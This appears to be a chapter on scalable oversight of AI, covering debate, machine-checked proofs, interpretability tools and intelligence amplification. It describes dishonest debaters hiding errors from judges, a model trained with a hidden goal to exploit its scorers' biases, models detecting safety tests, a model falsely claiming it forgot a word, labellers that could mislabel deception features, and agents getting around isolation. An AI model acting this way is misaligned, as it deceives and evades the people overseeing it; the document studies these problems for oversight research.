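Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bob wins. The judge only has to assess how long a passport takes, without comparing the beaches, weather or prices. Alice can't switch to Hawaii, because a debater who abandons an answer concedes that it was not the best.

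The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues describe as an empirical claim. A liar has to defend every part of her story, and each reply adds another statement that has to fit the facts. Her opponent chooses where to attack and needs to find only one statement that doesn't fit. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) is among the experimental papers that report a benefit. The proposal's obvious weak point is a judge who already believes the lie.

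### What a judge could decide in theory

Irving and colleagues also proved a result about an idealised debate judged by a computer program. The result concerns two classes of problems, P and PSPACE. P contains the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size, such as its square or cube. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve when the same kind of limit applies to its memory but not its time. Examples include finding the winner of a game of Go with a limited number of turns and simulating a simple physical system for an astronomical number of steps. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than P.

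A judge working alone in polynomial time, which means within the limit on steps, can decide only the problems in P. The theorem shows that for any problem in PSPACE there is such a judge who reaches the right answer by watching a debate between perfect players. The reason is that one can write every PSPACE question in the form:

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Here q is the question and H is the judge's verdict. In words, can Alice make a statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she can make another, and so on, until the judge decides for her? Checking every possible debate would take far too long, but if both sides play perfectly, a single debate shows the answer.

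Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 168 primes up to 1,000, but suppose Alice claims there are 169. She then has to say how many lie between 1 and 500 and how many between 501 and 1,000, and her two numbers have to add up to 169. The true counts are 95 and 73, so at least one of hers is false. If she says 95 and 74, Bob picks the upper half, and she has to split that too. After at most ten halvings they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. For primes up to 2^100 the debate takes about a hundred halvings, although nobody could check all 2^100 numbers one by one.

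Bob has to know the true counts to do this. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues offer it only as an analogy for debates between real systems, and they are unsure how far it carries over to people. In one of their examples, the debaters disagree about a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. By the end she is looking at a single step, such as whether the uniqueness of two things implies the uniqueness of a third. She might be able to check the logic without knowing what the things are, but she might also miss a flaw that depends on the meaning of a term she doesn't understand.

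### A tree of 781 questions

Dividing the work creates many small chances to go wrong. Suppose somebody splits a question five ways, splits each part five ways again, and continues until the tree is four levels deep. Counting every question as a node, there are:

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 nodes

If each node has an independent one in a thousand chance of containing an error, the chance that all 781 nodes are free of errors is 0.999^781, or about 46%. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of this in their toy problems, where accuracy fell slightly with each extra level.

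In a debate, the judge follows one path from the main question down to one of the 625 smallest questions. The path has five nodes, and the chance that all five are free of errors is 0.999^5, or 99.5%. If a node takes ten minutes to check, the path takes her 50 minutes, while the whole tree would take 130 hours.

Another remedy is redundancy, in which three people or models answer each node separately and the majority answer is used. A node is then wrong only when at least two of the three are, which happens about three times in a million. The table shows the effect at several error rates.

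| Errors per node | Whole tree free of errors | Whole tree, majority of three | Path of five free of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 46% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.04% | 79% | 95% |

Redundancy triples the work, to 2,343 answers, and the figures in the third column hold only if the three make their mistakes independently. If all three share one mistake in ten, the 99.8% falls to about 92%, and if they share every mistake, it returns to 46%. Copies of one model have had the same training, so they are likely to share many mistakes. People share some too, which is a problem for Irving and colleagues' suggestion that several judges could vote on each debate.

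The 46% needs careful interpretation because not every error spoils the final answer. A poor estimate of one bridge's cost will rarely change the answer about which transit system is better, but a single false step can ruin a proof. The 99.5% needs more care because it is the chance that the judge makes no mistake on the path the debaters chose. If only one of the 625 smallest claims is false and Bob picks branches at random, he leads her to it in one of every 625 debates on average.

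### Obfuscated arguments

The theory assumes that Bob can find Alice's lie. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported tests with human debaters and judges in which a dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They had no solution to this problem of obfuscated arguments, and thought it might be an important limit on amplification as well as debate.

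Factoring shows how both debaters can know that an argument is false without knowing where the error is. The number 8,051 is not prime because it equals 83 × 97. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors from 2 to 89 into five ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob tries the numbers, finds that 83 is a factor, and challenges her claim about the last range. If the number has 600 digits, they can still use a fast test to learn that it has factors, but nobody knows a practical way to find them, which is why some encryption relies on such numbers. Bob then knows that at least one of the five claims is false but has to guess which. If he picks a range without a factor, Alice's claim about that range is true, so further questions about it won't expose the error.

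If the judge decided against Alice whenever Bob claimed her argument had an error he couldn't locate, a dishonest Bob could defeat any long argument, even a correct one, by making that claim.

One possible solution is to require Alice to write out the whole argument in steps the judge could check. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates in which an honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of computation, even against a dishonest one who uses exponentially more. For a large program, however, writing out the whole argument would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works, and the debaters would lose much of the advantage of examining only the part in dispute.

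### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let Bob be uncertain. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too low or too high, and that subclaim is the next to be split. At the bottom of the tree a human judge decides whether the last claim is true, and Alice receives:

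reward = a × (outcome − p)

where p is Bob's probability, the outcome is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and a is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she accepted the figure. Bob loses whatever she gains. Higher up the tree, Bob's own probabilities for the parts stand in for the judge's verdict, so he pays for contradicting himself. Alice also gets a small reward at the outset, which is larger on average the more closely her answer agrees with Bob's estimate of the main claim.

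In the example of the 600-digit number, Bob believes that one of the five ranges contains the smaller factor but has no idea which. He therefore gives each of Alice's subclaims an 80% chance of being true, though he is certain that they are not all true. If Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, she can't do better than chance. When she bets that a probability is too low, she gains 0.2 four times in five and loses 0.8 the fifth time, which averages to zero. Her obfuscation therefore no longer gains her anything, and Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. If she knew that a particular subclaim was true, she could bet on it and gain 0.2 for certain.

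The guarantee assumes that when Alice argues honestly, she can answer every subclaim in her argument correctly and the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. Suppose a conclusion rests on five true subclaims. If it needs only a majority of them, three would have to fail to overturn it, so ρ = 5/3. If it needs all five, as a proof does, one failure is enough, so ρ = 5.

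This greatly affects the number of debates needed to get a useful training signal, which grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the depth of the tree. A tree four levels deep needs about 8 debates when a majority of subclaims is enough and 625 when every subclaim matters, which is no better than letting Bob challenge at random. The method therefore works much better for conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence, such as whether most studies support a drug, than for chains of strict deduction.

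If Alice's only argument is unstable, Bob can defeat it even when it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, since a false argument still loses on average. But an overseer who needs the correct answer may not get it.

The guarantee for Bob has its own weaknesses. The bound on the computation he may need includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and over a billion for ten. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Nobody could run its procedure for constructing him in practice, because each step requires the right answers, so training would have to find him some other way. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists the method as untested and proposes a trial with human participants. It adds that researchers may not be able to prove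 that such methods are stable.

Even experts can miss an error in this kind of argument. The July 2026 revision corrects the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability incorrectly. Three of the paper's six authors found and fixed the mistake.

### Machine-checked proof

For mathematics, where one wrong step invalidates a proof, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might supply proofs a machine can verify. Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, checks every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. It is as reliable at step 700 as at step 1, so the arithmetic of the 781 nodes hardly matters, and a proof of a million steps is about as trustworthy as one of ten. This is the clearest case of dividing work into parts, because people can leave all the checking to the machine, provided they trust the small program that does it.

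People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they mean, including the definitions it relies on and any assumptions added to it. This can be difficult. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 when both are natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook may have a different meaning. Contradictory assumptions are worse because they allow any conclusion to be proved. Lean will accept any claim about whole numbers that are greater than 5 and less than 3, because there are none. But the statement is usually far shorter than the proof, and an expert can often judge it without being able to follow the proof.

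Of the four jobs of oversight, a proof assistant takes over most of the judging and leaves people with the specifying. This helps only where people can write an exact specification. Programmers can define precisely what it means to sort a list and prove that a program does it, but nobody knows how to state formally that one transit system is better for a city than another.

### The 722 manuscripts

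On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, which provided a large test of this division of labour. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and released the results it considered significant, in 372 groups of related papers. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. If the same share applies to the groups, about 216 of them had no Lean proof.

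OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones, and that OpenAI revised 14 others. Lean catches this sort of error. Infobae credits outside experts with catching the sign error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that it found the problems in an internal audit.

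By late November, the assessment of the results was still provisional. Infobae quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that lack a Lean proof, which are the majority.

People have to read those, and some are barely readable. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The volume is less of an obstacle. If each of the 216 groups took one expert a month, 216 experts could finish in a month what would take one person 18 years. But few people know any given problem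 well enough to do this, and those who do must be willing. The Association for Human Mathematics has asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

A Lean proof does not guarantee that the paper it accompanies is correct either. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean proof attached. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the Lean proof with the written paper and found that they do not correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Readers who trusted the paper because of the Lean proof were still relying on an argument that nobody had verified.

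Lean also doesn't check what a company claims about its results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an earlier release, gave a Lean proof for each of its ten results. According to Scientific American, experts who read the paper found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without proper citation, although OpenAI had said the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade.

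OpenAI brought in outside experts sooner for its next three results, which it announced on 26 October. One is a claimed disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how quickly computers can solve certain problems. Inc. Russia reports that three complexity theorists, two of whom helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999, agreed to examine the proof, and that OpenAI published it together with a Lean version at their request. Lean can check the individual steps, so the theorists can concentrate on whether the formal statement contradicts the hypothesis.

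Another of the three results, on the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics, leaves much more of the checking to people. OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Each member would need about 40 hours to read it once, even at the average speed for ordinary prose.

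## The view that the system itself can be divided into parts people can understand

Amplification and debate divide up the work of checking an answer. Another proposal is to divide the system that produced the answer into parts people can understand. A mechanic can understand an engine because she can study separately what the fuel pump and the cylinders do. If a language model had parts like these, an overseer could see how it arrived at an answer, and might catch a bad reason behind one that looks good. Much of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network, is a search for such parts.

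### Simon's building

Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, explained when a complex system can be divided into parts people can understand. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than the interactions between them. In the short run, each part behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends on them only in aggregate, so a rough summary of the other parts is enough to predict its behavior.

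His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated rooms, and flimsy partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those within a room even out in a few hours, while differences between rooms take days to disappear. With ten rooms of ten cubicles each, an observer needs 100 thermometers at first, but only one per room after a few hours. A full table of the heat flows between cubicles has 10,000 entries, of which at most 1,000 are large.

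Simon acknowledged that very few of all conceivable systems have this property, but he thought it was common in nature, and he explained why with a story about two watchmakers. Tempus builds watches of 1,000 parts, and an unfinished watch falls apart whenever he is interrupted. Hora builds his from stable subassemblies of ten parts, so an interruption undoes only the subassembly he is working on. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch. Evolution is interrupted too, so the complex things it produces tend to have stable parts.

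This argument doesn't carry over well to neural networks. Training adjusts all of a network's connections a little at a time, and an interruption loses almost no progress because developers save the network as they go, so a design like Tempus's is no handicap. Researchers have to examine trained networks to find out whether they are nearly decomposable, and the answer depends on what the researchers count as a part.

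### Why single neurons are poor parts

A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron adds up the signals it receives, weighted by connection strength, and passes on a number. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so knowing that one is active reveals little, even though neurons seem the natural parts to study. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, meaning a pattern of activity across many neurons. When a direction stands for something recognisable, researchers call it a feature.

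Two neurons can represent three concepts. Their activity is a pair of numbers, which we can plot as a point on a page. Each concept has its own direction on the page, 120 degrees from the other two, for example (1, 0) for dogs, (−0.5, 0.87) for taxes and (−0.5, −0.87) for Tuesdays. The first neuron is then involved in all three. To read off a concept, we multiply each number in its pair by the activity of the matching neuron, add the results and treat a negative total as zero. When the text is only about dogs, this correctly gives 1 for dogs and 0 for the other two. When the text is about dogs and taxes, the two concepts interfere, and each comes out at 0.5 instead of 1.

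Superposition therefore works well as long as few concepts are active at once. That is true of most text, since a typical sentence involves only a small fraction of the concepts a model has learned. This sparsity also gives researchers a way to undo the superposition.

### Sparse dictionaries

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, looked for features in the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's language models. They used sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of directions and describe the network's activity on each token as a sum of a few of them:

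x̂ = b + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Training searches for the dictionary with the lowest average, over many tokens, of:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x) ‖d_i‖

Here x is the vector, or list of numbers, that makes up the layer's activity on one token, and x̂ is the dictionary's reconstruction of it. The direction of the i-th feature is d_i, and f_i(x) is how strongly that feature is active, which is zero or more. The constant b is the reconstruction's starting point, and the double bars mean the length of a vector. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for using features, and λ sets its weight. Without the factor ‖d_i‖, training could nearly eliminate the penalty by making every f_i tiny and every d_i enormous.

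If λ were zero, the dictionary could use thousands of features for every token, which would be accurate but no easier to understand than the neurons. If λ were very large, it would use none. Templeton and colleagues chose 5, but they say it is unclear how to trade accuracy against sparsity, because they want features people can interpret and the formula doesn't measure interpretability.

Their largest dictionary has 33,554,432 features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. One feature in a smaller dictionary responds to errors in computer code, including division by zero. It is active on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers forced the feature to be highly active on correct code, the model produced an error message for a bug that wasn't there. When they pushed its activation in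 the opposite direction on faulty code, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the bug. The label "code error" therefore fits both what activates the feature and how the feature affects the model's output.

Most of these features don't closely match any single neuron. For 82% of the features checked, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. But the features aren't quite parts in the way a fuel pump is, because the boundaries between them depend on the size of the dictionary. San Francisco has one feature in the dictionary of a million, two in the dictionary of four million and eleven in the largest.

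### Tracing one answer

A list of active features is still only a parts list. To explain an answer, researchers need to know how the features affect one another, and Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a way to draw this as an attribution graph. The steps are roughly these:

1. Train a replacement for the network's neurons that consists of sparse features.
2. Run a prompt through both versions, and add "error nodes" to make up any difference between them.
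3. Draw an arrow from each active feature to each later feature it affects. The arrow's weight is the first feature's activity times the strength of the connection, and a feature's total input is the sum of the arrows that reach it.
4. Remove the features and arrows that have little influence on the answer.
5. Group features with related meanings and label the groups.
6. Change the activity of a group in the original model, and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

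Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku with a replacement of 30 million features. One prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answers "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence or first worked out that the state is Texas. The graph shows that Dallas features activate Texas features, which, together with features for saying a capital, activate features for saying Austin. It also shows a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that works alongside the longer route.

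The test in step 6 makes this persuasive. The researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated the California features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". If it had relied entirely on the shortcut from Dallas, swapping the state would have made no difference. *ADAG* (2026), which automates the method, cites work that found a very similar circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from a different company, so the result isn't unique to Claude.

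However, the graph leaves out a good deal. Language models use attention to move information from one token to another, and the graph shows which information moved but not why. Nobody can interpret the error nodes. The replacement might also reach the right output by a different route than the original model, because training rewards it for using few features, and a short route often uses fewer. Swapping Texas for California rules this out for one step of one answer, but other answers need their own tests.

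### 280 years of labels

A person who spent one minute on each feature in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary would need:

33,554,432 minutes ÷ 60 ÷ 2,000 hours a year ≈ 280 working years

About 65% of these features were "dead", meaning they never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. Labelling only the live ones would take one person 98 years, or a team of 98 about a year. That would be expensive but feasible, and the labels would remain useful for as long as the model was in use. But Templeton and colleagues think the model quite likely has orders of magnitude more features than they found. With a hundred times as many live features, labelling would take one person about 9,800 years. They add that extracting every feature from every layer by current methods would take much more computing power than training the model did.

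The relations between features are a bigger problem. The 11.7 million live features form about 69 trillion pairs, and examining them at one minute per pair would take more than 500 million working years. Near-decomposability would help most here, because in a system like Simon's building, nearly all pairs could be safely ignored.

A small part of a model can account for much of how it produces a single answer. Ameisen and colleagues report that a full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, but that pruning removes about nine-tenths of the nodes with only a 20% reduction in the behaviour explained. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) likewise found in several language models that a small part of the network, mostly in the early layers, can reproduce the most likely outputs for a given input. Each input may use a different small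 part, though, so this does not divide the model into parts that an overseer could learn once and rely on afterwards.

Even the pruned graphs often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Lindsey and colleagues say that, when the method works, a trained person can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours. But each graph explains only one token of output. At one to two hours per graph, a person would need 500 to 1,000 working years to examine every token of a million-token transcript, like those from the attack on Hugging Face, compared with 52 hours to read it.

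One way to reduce this is to explain more at once. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) extends the graphs from single tokens to whole turns of a conversation. In one test, a model received twelve paragraphs of instructions and eight questions, each relevant to one paragraph. The share of the answer that the graph traced to the right paragraph rose for every question. The test was easy because Claude had written both the instructions and the questions to match. Still, an overseer may only have time for a coarse account like this.

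### Letting AI write the labels

Millions of features are too many for people to label by hand, so Templeton and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus, a larger model. It read texts that activated a feature, wrote a description, and used the description to predict where else the feature would be active. The accuracy of these predictions gave a score for the description without human judgement. Claude also rated how well descriptions fitted particular passages, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match.

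The graphs also need labels. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* automates the labeling, which its author decided to do after spending several days annotating the Dallas graph on paper. *ADAG* divides a graph's features into 64 groups and has a language model describe each group. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) also uses language models to label graphs.

An overseer who relies on these labels has to trust the AI system that wrote them, which may resemble the one she is examining. She can check a random sample of a thousand labels in about 17 hours, at a minute each. If 20 are wrong, the error rate is about 2%, which implies some 235,000 wrong labels among the 11.7 million live features, and she wouldn't know which they were. Sampling is even less useful if the labeller misdescribes only the most important features. If it gave harmless-sounding labels to the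 twelve features most closely tied to deception, a random sample of a thousand would have about a 0.1% chance of including any of them.

An overseer can test a feature's label without trusting the person or machine that wrote it. If the label is "code error", artificially increasing the feature's activation should make the model produce errors. But someone has to choose which of the millions of labels to test, and they have no reason to pick a false one that sounds uninteresting.

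### How much the accounts capture

There is no single figure for how much of a model's behaviour researchers can explain. The published figures measure different things:

| Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in the middle layer's activity that the dictionary reproduces | at least 65% | Templeton and colleagues |
| London boroughs with a feature in the largest dictionary | about 60% | Templeton and colleagues |
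| Prompts on which the replacement and original models have the same most likely next token | 50% | Ameisen and colleagues |
| Prompts on which the graphs give satisfying insight | about a quarter | Lindsey and colleagues |

The clearest evidence that the dictionary is incomplete is that it lacks features for some of the boroughs, even though Claude 3 Sonnet can list them all. Concepts that are rare in the training text are the least likely to have a feature. This is a problem for safety, since an overseer may care most about rare behaviour.

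The 50% agreement comes from a small, 18-layer model, and the test left out prompts on which the model was wrong or very confident, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. But disagreements accumulate over longer text. If the two models agreed on each token independently half the time, they would agree on all of a ten-token sentence about once in a thousand tries.

Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden goal, which was to exploit the biases of the systems used to score its answers. They found that features for those biases were active in every conversation with the model, even when the biases were irrelevant. But they warn that their method is very likely to miss important computation, and that finding no problem is only modest evidence that a model is safe.

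Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and an examination would detect the danger a quarter of the time and never raise a false alarm. After a clean result the chance is still:

0.2 × 0.75 ÷ (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8) ≈ 16%

If the examination caught 95% of dangerous models, the same result would lower the chance to about 1%. The starting figure and detection rates are invented, but they illustrate why completeness matters much more for clearing a model than for catching a dangerous one.

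Some researchers have changed their priorities because of results like these. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* that features from sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful intent in users' requests than a linear probe, a simpler tool that uses a single direction fitted to labelled examples. The probe also did better on requests unlike those it had been trained on. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In December, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it set aside the goal of fully reverse-engineering networks in favour of narrower problems on which progress is easier to measure.

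But a probe can only find what somebody has thought to look for. Templeton and colleagues asked their model to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it replied that it had. Among the active features, they noticed one for internal conflict, which they say they might not have predicted. When they made that feature more active, the model's reply gave the word. A probe is probably the better choice for a known danger with plenty of examples, while a dictionary of features is more useful for finding problems nobody expected.

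### Words a model is ready to say

Anthropic's researchers have also turned to something narrower than a full inventory. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which looks only for concepts that a model is in a position to put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change inside the network affects what the model is likely to say, either immediately or later:

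J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the network's activity at layer ℓ on token t, h_final,t′ is its activity at the last layer on the same or a later token t′, and E is an average over positions in a thousand prompts. Multiplying the current activity by J_ℓ and converting the result gives a ranked list of words. Averaging picks out what the activity disposes the model to output in general, rather than its effect in one context.

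In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. The model wrote only the sentence, but the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". In another test, they told the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer", and when they replaced the "Soccer" direction with the "Rugby" direction, the model named rugby.

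The researchers use the name "J-space" for the set of activity patterns that can be made by combining a few of these word directions. Only about 25 words are meaningfully active at a time, and the J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the network's activity, but its influence is far greater than that share suggests. The researchers split the representations of various concepts into a part inside the J-space, typically 6–7% of the variation, and the remainder outside it. Swapping the inside part brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%. The 65% in the table above is therefore hard to interpret, because a dictionary that misses a third of the variation may have missed very little that matters or a great deal.

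An overseer can read 25 words much more easily than a graph with thousands of arrows. Reading them takes about six seconds, but reading the list from one layer for every token of a million-token transcript would take about 1,750 hours. Software can search the lists for suspicious words instead. In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had detected the test. Removing the corresponding representations could bring out harmful behaviour that had not appeared before. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

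The lens also has gaps. It finds only concepts that are single tokens, though the researchers discuss extensions, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the network. A model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. When Claude continued a story in the past tense, it used the right tense even though "past" didn't appear in the lens. The word did appear when the researchers asked when the events took place. Anthropic says in its summary that the J-space plays no part in most of what the model does, such as speaking fluently and recalling simple facts. Complex reasoning suffers without the J-space, so an elaborate scheme would probably leave traces there, but a harmful habit that had become automatic might not.

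The results are recent, and most come from the company that built the models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

### Building systems in separate parts

All these methods take a finished network and look for parts in it. Developers could instead build systems whose parts are separate from the start. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argued for a version of this called Comprehensive AI Services. He thought that many AI services, each with a bounded task, could together provide everything people want from a superintelligent system, including the development of new services, without any single agent pursuing its own goals. One service might translate documents while another designed circuits. An overseer could examine each service and the messages between them, much as Simon's observer watches the rooms.

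Developers have since moved in the other direction and now sell general models that translate, write code and run errands. This is partly because one model can combine the many things it has learned, and users don't have to decide which service they need. The barriers between parts also need maintenance, as OpenAI found in July 2026 when its agents got around their isolation.

Another option is to build the separation into the network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, published in November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the connection weights were zero, so each neuron could affect only a few others. The circuits that performed a set of simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One circuit determines whether quoted text in a program should end with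 a single or a double quotation mark. It detects the opening mark, records its type, and copies that to the end of the text, in few enough steps for a person to check them all.

Gao and colleagues estimated that such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. At that rate, a model that would normally cost $1 million to train would cost $100 million to $1 billion. A developer might pay that for a small model used for a critical task, but probably not for its main product.

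Dividing a model into parts may not help an overseer if developers did it for other reasons, because each part may still do a similar mix of work. Many large models already contain "experts", which are blocks of neurons, and use only a few of them for each token to save computing power. When the French company Mistral examined how its model Mixtral assigned tokens to experts, it found no obvious pattern by topic.

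### Parts and wholes

People might understand every part of a system and still be unable to predict what the whole will do. Simon himself wrote that it is no trivial matter to infer the properties of the whole from the properties of the parts and the laws of their interaction. Suppose one feature in an agent represents "the user is in a hurry" and makes requests for confirmation less likely, while another represents "this disk is nearly full" and makes deleting old files more likely. Even if both labels are accurate and each effect is sensible on its own, together they can make the agent delete somebody's files without asking.

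Near-decomposability would limit this sort of surprise, because the important interactions would be inside parts small enough to study. But weak links can have large effects. *Simon on complexity* (2013) points out that non-linear causation is a problem for Simon's view. If a room in his building has a sprinkler that goes off at a certain temperature, a little heat through the wall can set it off and flood the room. Sparse features have thresholds too. They stay at zero until their input is high enough, so a small signal from a distant part of the network can switch one on.

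The usual reply is that an overseer doesn't need to understand the whole system. Monitoring the few parts that matter for safety, such as those involved in deception, might be enough, and it requires far less of her than understanding how all the features interact. The lens results are the best evidence that this approach could work, since the word "secretly" is a useful warning even to someone who doesn't know how the rest of the model works.

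But an alarm is enough only if the dangerous behaviour passes through the parts it monitors, and someone knows in advance which parts those are. The agent that deletes files would not set off an alarm for deception, because it is not being deceptive. Templeton and colleagues also caution that a model can represent lying without lying. Their features often respond to discussions of a concept as well as instances of it, so a deception feature may be active while the model summarises a spy novel.

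That makes false alarms likely, and people have to review them. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 is deceptive and that an alarm correctly classifies 99% of honest answers and 99% of deceptive ones. Among a million answers, it would catch 99 of the 100 deceptive ones but also flag 9,999 honest ones. A person who spent ten minutes on each flagged answer would need about 1,700 hours to review them all, and about 99% would turn out to be honest.

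## The view that people should be made more intelligent

A small group of writers would rather raise human ability than divide the work or the system into parts that people can already handle. Cognitive enhancement is any intervention that raises ability, such as drinking coffee, but these writers want intelligence amplification, which means raising general intelligence well beyond today's range. They think alignment is too hard for the people now working on it, but that people somewhat more capable than the greatest scientists of the past might manage it.

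### From machines to people

The original intelligence amplifier, proposed by W. Ross Ashby in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956), was a machine. Ashby, who formulated the law of requisite variety, thought people had built a civilisation beyond their understanding. He argued that looking for a genius to sort it out would achieve little, since tests found few people with an IQ above 150 and nobody above 200. He wrote that the Romans might have tried to increase physical power by breeding stronger slaves, but the great gain came from steam.

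Ashby treated intelligence as the ability to select the right answer from many possible ones. Suppose he needs a plumber and knows of two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits. In the same way, a person could name a few goals for the economy and leave a machine, which Ashby called an intelligence amplifier, to search for a way of organising society that met them. His examples were fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. The machine might choose a permanent curfew to reduce crime, so a lot depends on whether the person has named everything she cares about. Today we would call the amplifier an AI system, and the difficulty of naming every goal an alignment problem.

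Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, treated a person and her language, tools, methods and training as one system that engineers could improve in his report *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). To show how much tools matter, he tied a brick to a pencil and tried to write with it. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) considered improving the brain itself, with genetic selection as one of several routes to greater intelligence. He expected smarter people to build advanced AI sooner, but thought they might also be better prepared for it, because controlling such a system leaves little room for trial and error.

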